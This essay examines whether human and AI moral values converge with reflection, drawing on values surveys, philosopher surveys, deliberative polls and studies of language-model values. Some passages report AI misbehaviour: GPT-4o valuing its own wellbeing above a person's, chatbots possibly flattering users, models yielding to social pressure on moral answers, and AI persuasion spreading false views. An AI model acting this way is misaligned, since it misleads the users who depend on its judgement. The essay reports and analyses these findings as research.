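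The researchers condense the answers into two scales. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end care a great deal about religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority, and reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those at the self-expression end give more weight to tolerance, gender equality, quality of life and having a say in decisions. Together the two scales account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on key questions.

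Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, and Christian Welzel attributed the pattern to economic development. Industrialisation moves a society towards secular-rational values, and the growth of a knowledge economy moves it towards self-expression, because more people grow up taking survival for granted. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes humanity as being in the middle of "an emancipatory moral progression".

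They also report that countries have kept "astoundingly stable" positions relative to one another. The two findings are compatible, because countries can all move in the same direction without getting closer together. World Values Survey data from some 20 countries between 1981 and 2007 showed "almost no evidence of a convergence of values". Attitudes to marriage, family and gender had changed in parallel, leaving the societies as distinct as they were at the start.

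People can also agree on a word but disagree about what it involves. In the survey's 2004 interviews in Iraq, 85% said democracy was the best form of government, while more than 80% said they would not want foreigners as neighbours, over twice the level in any other society.

### Whether the gaps are closing

A larger analysis, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), suggests that the gaps have grown. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite it in a footnote to the Forethought essay, but say that they have not vetted it and that such measurements depend heavily on which values researchers choose. Jackson and Medvedev used survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected in seven waves between 1981 and 2022. For the 40 questions about values asked in every wave, they put each country's average answer on a common scale from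 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation across countries, which rises as the averages spread apart.

The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about individual freedom and obedience, rising 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

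| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The figures for Australia and Pakistan come from the first and last times each country took part, and those for Canada and Hong Kong cover roughly 2000 to 2020.

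The two countries moved in opposite directions only on the question about obedience. On the others both became more permissive, and the gap widened because one moved faster. An optimist could say that a new moral view widens the gap at first, because some countries adopt it early, and that the others catch up later. The timing gives this some support. Among 33 countries with data from each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant further change in the 2010s.

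The comparison between Canada and Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with optimism about moral convergence. Income per person in both places rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 over those two decades, but Hong Kong ended the period less accepting of homosexuality than Canada had been at the start. Across Asia and Africa, support for the most divisive of these values hardly changed in 40 years. If the rest of the world is catching up, it is doing so very slowly, and higher incomes alone are not enough to make it happen.

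Newer work also points to both shared change and lasting differences. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a 2025 survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, mapped 150 unwritten rules about how to behave in ordinary situations. The title states the main result. Rules of everyday conduct are quite different from views about what makes a future good, so the study extends the earlier finding to a new subject more than it tests it. The eighth wave of the values survey should provide a direct test. It began in January 2024 and was due to run until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*.

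These surveys record what people think now, usually without much reflection, so someone who expects views to converge after a great deal of thought could accept all of their results.

### People who reflect for a living

Professional philosophers have reflected on moral questions more than most people. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) reported the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which they sent to 7,685 philosophers around the world who teach in universities and mostly publish in English. About 23% completed it.

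Of the philosophers who answered the question, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, and 26.1% towards antirealism. But philosophers have not agreed on what those truths are. When asked about moral theories, 37.0% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32.1% chose deontology, which starts from duties, and 30.6% chose consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Respondents could choose more than one. They also disagreed about what makes a life go well: 53.2% thought that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, 18.6% favoured getting what one desires, and 12.7% favoured pleasure or other experiences.

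If the answers to these three questions are independent, only about 12% of philosophers would hold the most popular answer to all three. That counts against full convergence, although it is far more than the one person in a million that partial convergence requires. However, the labels are broad, and two virtue ethicists may want very different futures.

Surveying the same people twice gives a rough idea of how further reflection changes their views. Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009, and some philosophers answered both. Counting only those who chose a single theory, consequentialism fell from 29.4% to 23.7% over the 11 years, deontology fell from 22.8% to 20.8%, and virtue ethics rose from 16.0% to 18.7%. Support became more evenly split among the three theories, which is the opposite of convergence. Realism gained 1.5 percentage points. Most of the shifts on the survey's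 questions were small.

An optimist can fairly object that philosophers are far from ideal reasoners. Their answers about whether to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether they had first considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. An AI adviser could point out such inconsistencies. Academics may also get more attention for defending a distinctive position than for agreeing with their colleagues.

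Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. About 82% said abortion in the first trimester is permissible, and 75% said capital punishment is not. But more than half the respondents worked in the United States, and people with similar educations and politics may agree for reasons that have little to do with philosophy. Specialist opinion is also hard to interpret. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have persuaded them, or believers may have been more likely to choose the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say their data cannot show which.

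### Rival explanations of past agreement

Whether past moral change is a good guide to the future depends on what caused it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe several possible causes that have little to do with moral insight.

Liberal values may have spread largely by luck, because the countries that held them industrialised early and won the major conflicts of the twentieth century. If industrialisation had begun in China, people today might put less weight on the individual, and a victory for Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union could have spread far more authoritarian values. If this explanation is right, whoever happens to gain the lead will determine which values prevail after AGI, and nothing makes those values likely to be correct.

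A more systematic, economic explanation is that societies with liberal and egalitarian views may have done better in the industrial and post-industrial economy, perhaps because they made better use of people's talents. The survey researchers Inglehart and Welzel emphasise a different mechanism, in which growth gives ordinary people security, education and jobs that require independent thought. People then want more freedom and are better able to demand it. The World Values Survey brochure used this theory to predict that authoritarian countries would probably become more liberal over the following 15 to 20 years.

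Most of that period has passed, and political scientists now write a lot about democratic backsliding. Welzel replied that such accounts neglect the cultural foundations of autocracy and democracy, according to Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy’s long-term, but fragile appeal*. The survey researchers think pressure for liberalisation builds as younger generations replace older ones. Because this process takes generations, it can continue through a bad decade, but the theory is also hard to test in the time that may remain before AGI.

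The two economic mechanisms would have different effects once human labour lost its economic value. If liberal societies prospered because free and educated workers produce more, that advantage disappears when machines do the work, and a government could neglect its people's education and freedom without becoming poorer. If security is what makes people value self-expression, abundance could spread those values further, provided that ordinary people receive a share of it. But they would still lose some of the means to act on their values, since a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labour, and rulers could pay less attention to them even as they became more liberal.

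Conformity is another possible cause of moral agreement. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and lose chances to cooperate, and states that offend their neighbours risk their trade or safety. People may later come to believe in what they first did under pressure. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining religious practice for much of the nineteenth century, while the US federal government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A survey today would find that they agree with other Americans, but would not show that this agreement began with a government threat.

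Britain similarly pressed other states to end their slave trades. After banning its own in 1807, it used treaties, payments and its navy to make others follow. Brazil suppressed its trade in 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours to seize slave ships. Forethought's essay cites conversion by conquest and the adoption of democratic values in Germany and Japan after 1945 as further examples of power shaping belief. Power can spread bad views as well as good ones. Many people today think the US government was right about polygamy and Britain was right about slavery, but conquerors have also imposed religions on people who had no better reason to accept them than to reject them.

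Pressure to conform could weaken after AGI if each group's machines supplied everything it needed, because the group would have less to lose by offending others. Groups' values might then drift apart. If one group held most of the power, the pressure could instead become overwhelming. The survey evidence suggests some limit to how far trade and contact alone can bring values together. Both grew enormously between 1981 and 2022, while national opinions about divorce and homosexuality moved further apart. Outside pressure may change laws and official statements more readily than it changes private opinion.

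### Judging progress by inherited values

Even a clear trend towards agreement would not show that people were agreeing on the right things. Someone who compares the moral views of 1800 with today's will probably find today's better, but history also shaped the values they are judging by. If the authoritarian powers had won, their descendants might look back on a steady improvement in discipline and loyalty.

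In a footnote, the Forethought essay illustrates the problem with a scene from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Friends spread along a beach at sunset each see a line of reflected light on the water leading straight to them. Any of them might feel lucky to be standing in the right place. People in any period can likewise see moral history as leading to themselves.

This makes the success of modern values weak evidence that they are correct, though it does not show that they are mistaken. A change in values would be better evidence if people in the past had reason to make it by their own standards, for example because they were wrong about the facts or applied a principle inconsistently. Some of the case against slavery may pass that test, but changes in how people weigh freedom against obedience are less likely to pass it.

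Moorhouse and MacAskill also show how different the record looks to a total utilitarian, who thinks the world is better the more happiness it contains. American women averaged more than four children each until the late nineteenth century. If that had continued, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy, so a total utilitarian may regard the fall in family size as an enormous loss. Imprisonment has also risen greatly, and fear of new technology has held back nuclear power and medicines. These judgements are all disputable, but few people would think to count smaller families as moral decline. People remember the changes they approve of, and may face disapproval for calling a popular change a mistake.

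### Victims who cannot speak for themselves

Even if moral progress has been real and its causes continue, they may not correct every remaining wrong. Women, workers and people subject to racial discrimination won many of their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others, none of which chickens can do. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. The number rose in the same century that many countries extended civil rights to people who had lacked them.

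Other people can speak on animals' behalf, and they have persuaded some of those who think hardest about the question. In the PhilPapers Survey, 44.9% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat is normally wrong. Among those who took a position, specialists in applied ethics were less likely than other philosophers to approve of eating both meat and animal products (41% compared with 55%), though people who already cared about animals may have been more likely to specialise in the subject. Argument seems able to change opinions without help from the victims, but so far it has not stopped the animal farming industry from growing.

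Several questions that matter for a mostly-great future involve beings in a similar position. Developers might design digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy serving people, and some philosophers would still think it wrong to make them. Asking these minds if they object would not settle the question. People who could live happy lives but never come into existence cannot complain either. Someone would have to take up these causes without being pressed to, and persuade people who might gain by ignoring them.

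### Whether argument made a difference

A defender of convergence can reply that people sometimes changed their minds because of good arguments, and that power only spread the result. British abolition is a promising case, because Britain had to turn against its own slave trade before it could press other countries to end theirs. In the late 1780s, campaigners published evidence about conditions on slave ships, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano described their experiences. In 1792 the House of Commons received more than 500 petitions against the trade. Most signatories had nothing to gain from abolition. When Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, it also agreed to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation, a large cost for taxpayers to accept if the motive was purely economic.

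Abolition had other causes too. Historians disagree about how profitable the slave colonies still were. Enslaved people fought for their own freedom, most successfully in the revolution that created Haiti, and a large uprising in Jamaica shortly before the 1833 vote made slavery look more dangerous to maintain. Parliament also took 15 years to ban the trade after the petitions of 1792. Argument probably helped to decide what Britain did and when, but in Brazil naval force mattered a great deal. Historians cannot separate these causes cleanly, but controlled studies of persuasion can at least try to isolate the effect of argument.

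Abolitionists won support mostly by asking people to apply beliefs they already held, such as that cruelty is wrong and that all people are children of God, to victims they had ignored. They supplied missing facts and exposed an inconsistency. AI advisers could do the same for factory farming, and perhaps for digital minds. Abolition gives much less reason to expect agreement on questions where people don't share such beliefs, such as which of many possible kinds of happiness is best.

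## Experiments on argument and deliberation

To isolate the effect of argument, experimenters give some people time, information and arguments and compare them with people who get none.

### A weekend in Dallas

In the 1980s the political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the chance to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts with opposing views. They then repeat the survey. Participants don't have to reach a group decision and their answers are confidential, so they have little reason to fake agreement.

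Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, reported on a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions but did not attend. Twenty-six of the proposals sharply divided the parties, with at least 15% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats starting at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10.

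The gap between the parties' average answers narrowed significantly on 20 of those 26 proposals. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democrats also became more opposed, but Republicans moved further, so the gap between their average answers shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33. On the most ambitious redistribution plans, it was Democrats who changed their minds, by as much as 40 percentage points. The control group hardly changed.

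In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later. They averaged each person's answers to the 26 divisive questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
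| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the shift in opinions had disappeared, except on health care, and the lasting effect seemed to vanish once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group. Participants' voting still differed from the control group's a year later, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

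The participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. Someone hopeful about convergence can reasonably reply that reflection after AGI could last longer than a weekend. But if opinions formed in good conditions fade when people return to ordinary life, a society would have to maintain those conditions until it had made its important decisions.

### Agreeing on a statement

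Deliberative polls are expensive, and AI could make something like them available to everybody. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

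In groups of about five, each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the winner. Members then wrote criticisms, which the system used to produce a revised statement. A separate test compared the system with 75 amateur mediators, whom the researchers had trained and offered bonuses. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time.

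The researchers also asked people for their own positions before and after a session of about an hour. They scored each group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on either side, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. A group that goes from three against two to four against one gains 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one more person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups, whose 372 members only read and rated one another's opinions.

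People can endorse a joint statement without changing their minds. In two-thirds of cases, participants said the group's statement expressed their current view better than their own original text. But in 60% of cases they said their view had not changed, and in only 30% did they say it had moved towards the group's. So in at least a quarter of cases, participants preferred the joint statement while reporting no change of view. Tessler and colleagues accept that some people may have endorsed a statement as a fair summary of a disagreement.

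Their stronger evidence that opinions changed comes from an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the groups' opinions tended to shift in the same direction. Views on Brexit did not change, but support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%.

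Critics have questioned the value of this kind of agreement. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science* that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how its designers had built it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

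The designers' choices also affect which statement wins. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that an earlier version could give everyone's preferences equal weight or consider only the most dissatisfied member. They see this as an advantage because a community can choose the rule it considers fair. But the same opinions can produce different "common ground" under different rules, and people who disagree about values may also disagree about the rule.

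AI can also help opponents get along without bringing their opinions closer together. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one participant in each divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. Better relations could make bargaining easier even without convergence.

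### Private conversations with AI

People with their own AI advisers may do much of their reflecting alone with them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading chatbots. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls.

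But the conversations did not bring people closer together. The partisan gap had shrunk by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale in the original polls on US policy, but it barely changed after the chatbot conversations. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they are not sure.

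These results cast some doubt on the idea that good advice is enough for convergence. A population can become better informed, and even shift in a sensible direction on average, while its members disagree as much as before. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants in earlier polls who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all, so discussion with people who disagree may cause much of the change in opinion.

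*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with the simulated reflections that Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine, at least if the simulations use current models. Shao recreated 100 human group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle, with AI agents that each started from one participant's answer. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points in the models' chat mode and 44 in their reasoning mode. Agreement among the agents was a poor guide to whether they were right.

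### From conclusions to conduct

Full convergence also requires people to act on what they conclude. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether moral argument changes behavior among 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, with an optional video. The others did the same with an article on the ethics of giving to charity. Singer and Cokelet expected the first group to buy less meat, and Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

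The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the group that studied charity. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group and 29% of the charity group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. The groups differed less in their plans, with 42% of the meat group and 37% of the charity group planning to avoid such meat when they could.

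The effect lasted at least several weeks, and Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reported no sign of a reversal in the two months of data. The effect did not appear in a second measure, restaurant vouchers, which only a third of students used. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, so their example, as well as the argument, may have influenced students.

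Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) reported a follow-up in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They taught the material to 730 students, using assistants with a mixture of diets. The proportion who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students with available receipts, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases, while it did not change in a comparison group. The pandemic prevented the researchers from checking whether the effect lasted a year. The paper also describes an experiment by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about meat's effects on health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% of those students' purchases to 54%, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

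The argument about charity had less effect. In the first experiment, students in the charity group read Singer's case that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. Afterwards they were slightly less likely to plan to avoid luxuries than students who had studied meat. They may have resented the challenge, or better understood what they would have to give up. Either way, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects moral argument to persuade the very rich to part with their resources.

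Professional ethicists have had much longer for their conclusions to affect them. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors across many kinds of conduct, including giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers and stealing library books. These comparisons can't show how the same people would have behaved without studying ethics, and some ethicists may have concluded that their conduct was fine. The second explanation fits meat-eating less well, because philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is bad, but reported eating it about as often.

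The results for students show that reaching a moral conclusion can change how a person acts, though the results for professors show how weak that effect can be. Internalists, who think moral belief always motivates to some degree, can accept both results. But full convergence requires motivation strong enough to determine how people use most of what they own.

### Taking advice from a wiser self

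If an AI could tell people what they would believe after ages of careful thought, many might ignore it and conclude that their more reflective self had gone wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who buys their partner a birthday present even though their more reflective self would disapprove.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect their views to survive it, or see their idealised self as alien and unwelcome. The available survey evidence bears on this only indirectly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were responding to a description of the process, without having seen what it could produce. Some might also trust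 an AI adviser that modelled their own thinking more than one that managed a public meeting.

Unlike people who defer to an adviser, the students who were persuaded to give up some meat had heard the reasons and could judge them. An adviser might persuade people even of a conclusion they would have rejected at the start, by taking small steps that they understood and accepted one by one. But that takes time and attention. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf because attention for reading, writing and returning to a discussion is limited. Someone who delegates in this way gets a conclusion without having followed the reasoning, and then has to decide whether to trust it.

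### When AI does the persuading

An AI that can lead people to the truth by small steps can also lead them to false conclusions. People have corrected some moral errors by arguing in public, where opponents could expose weak reasoning. If AI systems optimised for persuasion take over most of that arguing, the views that spread may be those with the most effective advocates. This could happen even if power remained widely shared. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an extreme version, in which some ideas are like black holes because anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them and nobody who adopts them gives them up.

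Groups can also drift without anyone trying to manipulate them. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents developed shared expressions. When agents made up a large share of a group, its members converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative expressions. People in these groups also showed less of their usual resistance to AI-generated wording. An observer might not be able to tell this consensus from one that people reached by themselves. Choosing words is very different from choosing values, but moral debate also depends on the terms people use.

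The six chatbots in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment had broadly similar effects on opinion. This is reassuring if the effects come from accurate information, and the match with deliberative polls is some evidence that they do. But if the models share a mistake, millions of users could adopt it at once, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that a chatbot may move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. Detecting this would require examining the arguments as well as where opinions end up.

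### From hours to ages

These experiments rule out some extreme forms of pessimism. Committed partisans can change their minds, and a single ethics class can change what some students buy for lunch. Inferring what would happen over thousands of years is much harder.

Fishkin and colleagues expected the parties to move closer because partisans had mostly heard one side of each argument. A second weekend might narrow the gap less than the first, since participants would already have heard the other side. A hundredth might not narrow it at all, or might reveal deeper disagreements that the first had left untouched. The participants in Dallas discussed refugees and carbon emissions, where people often share goals but disagree about how to reach them. They did not have to decide which new kinds of mind to create or which experiences are best.

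Short experiments could also underestimate the effect of reflection. People have little chance to rethink their whole outlook in ten minutes with a chatbot or a weekend with strangers, and an argument that seems weak at first may become convincing after years of thought. Researchers could learn more by bringing the same people back repeatedly over several years and measuring whether their views kept converging with each round. The closest existing evidence may be the repeated survey of philosophers, which found no movement towards a single moral theory.

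## Tests of whether AI models come to share values

Anyone who reflects on ethics after AGI will probably have AI advisers, so it matters whether those advisers agree with one another and what they agree on. AI models are also the only non-human minds that can already answer moral questions. Researchers can ask weak and strong models the same questions and see whether more capable models have more similar values. If humans, aliens and AIs would all converge after enough reflection, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's broadest scenario, today's models might already show early signs of convergence.

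### Comparing values between models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a trend in 23 language models. They put together 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model to choose between pairs of them. From the choices they estimated a utility for each event, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. Models do not always give the same answer, so each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model picks event x over event y is then

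Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the model picks x half the time. If x's mean is higher by one unit of the combined uncertainty, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more similar utilities, and this held across model families. The largest models also contradicted themselves less. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled cases.

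Part of the apparent convergence could be an effect of noise, since weaker models answered more erratically. If two models' real preferences have a correlation of 0.9, but half the variation in each model's measured utilities is random error, the measured correlation will be about 0.45. If the error falls to 5% of the variation, the measured correlation rises to about 0.86, even though the preferences are no more alike.

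People would also not welcome some of the values that emerged. The choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Agreement on exchange rates like these would not count as the full convergence that Forethought describes, which has to be accurate as well as widespread.

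*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found even more similarity among five American and five Chinese models when it gave them everyday dilemmas. Its 15,000 questions were based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, and each offered four possible actions that expressed different values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. Every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99 in how often they chose each of ten values. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, the correlations between individuals ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

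The contrast is weaker than it looks. Two models could choose benevolence equally often and still disagree about many particular dilemmas. Each person answered about 107 questions, while most models answered 75,000 queries, so chance made the people's profiles more varied. The average profile of the 47 people also had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the models. Models that had learned to give the most typical human answer would produce this result without any moral reasoning of their own.

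*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) reports a trend that seems to go the other way. Kirgis used the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral intuitions rest on six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. He asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. He compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

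For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. They put more weight on care, fairness and liberty, and less on loyalty and authority. Models from the same developer also tended to cluster. Kirgis calls the results preliminary because he had few questions and only one human sample.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models tend to have moral preferences closer to people's. The study tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The distance between the models' preferences and people's was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10. At that rate, making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving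 the distance requires a model about a thousand times larger. Model size explained only half the variation in this distance.

| Study | Models | What the researchers compared | More capable or larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | Preferences among 500 events, between models | More like each other |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | How often each model chose ten values | No trend tested; all nearly identical |
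| Kirgis | 21 | Ratings of 116 moral violations, with Americans' ratings | Further from people |
| *Scaling Laws* | 75 configurations | Choices in driverless-car dilemmas, with people's choices | Closer to people |

Most of these findings can be true together. If the larger models from every developer put more weight on care and less on loyalty, they could become more like each other while moving away from the average American. Kirgis writes in his abstract that differences between models also grow with capability, which would contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But his detailed results are about the models' distance from the human baseline.

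The findings of Kirgis and the Moral Machine study conflict more directly, since both measure how far models' moral judgments are from people's. But the driverless-car dilemmas are about whose lives to save, and have little to do with loyalty to an employer or obedience to a parent. A model's judgments could move closer to people's on the first subject and further away on the others. Which trend is stronger should matter little to someone interested in moral truth, because average human opinion may be mistaken.

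### Giving models time to reason

Greater capability is only a rough substitute for longer reflection. Madur (2026) tested reflection more directly in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, giving 100 moral scenarios to five leading models, first with their reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting, then with it on. Overall agreement hardly changed, rising from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

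The five models had disagreed about 21 of the scenarios when answering instantly. On these, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed after reasoning. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. The overall increase was no longer statistically significant once Madur allowed for the number of tests he had run.

Even the modest improvement may be partly an artefact. Madur chose these 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so a second set of answers would probably show more agreement there even if reasoning had no effect. For the same reason, some disagreement would appear on the other 79, where the models had first been unanimous. This seems to have happened, since overall agreement would have risen to roughly 0.84 if the models had stayed unanimous on the 79.

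The models did not reason for long, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 tokens, or a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Reasoning changed a model's verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and the ethical theory it cited in 9% to 19%. Models often gave a new justification for the same answer, so the justifications may have had little to do with the answers. The experiment provides little evidence about what would happen after the equivalent of years of thought.

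### Whether models have settled values

Two models' values can converge only if each model's values are fairly stable across questions. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested for this stability using some of the events that Mazeika and colleagues had used. A model that prefers saving ten people to funding a museum should also prefer saving twenty. If it chooses the museum over saving twenty, its choices do not reflect a consistent preference.

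Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 events, running from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the event as the event improved.

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
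| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% at one step is enough to fail, so many failures may be trivial. But the standard model did worse than Mini in both modes, which is evidence against the idea that coherence simply increases with model size. Every version did better with reasoning. This mildly supports the view that reflection makes confused values more coherent, though two models could each become more coherent and still have different values.

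Smaller models can fail more basic tests. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three of them to reason about three variants of each scenario using a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. They translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between them. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The largest model had only 20 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the leading models.

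An adviser also needs to keep a sound judgement when its user objects. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving a reason. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and gave up 32% of their right answers when pushed towards the wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. More capable models were better at resisting pressure towards wrong answers on factual questions, but not on moral ones. Asking the models to reason first made them yield more to pressure towards both right and wrong answers.

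Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are "direction-blind" about morality, but their data support a weaker claim. Before any pressure, the models chose the answers that the ETHICS benchmark counts as right only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on two-option questions. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, there is no reason to expect it to resist pressure in one direction more than in the other. The result might therefore reflect the format of the questions, or a failure to understand them, more than a special weakness in moral judgement.

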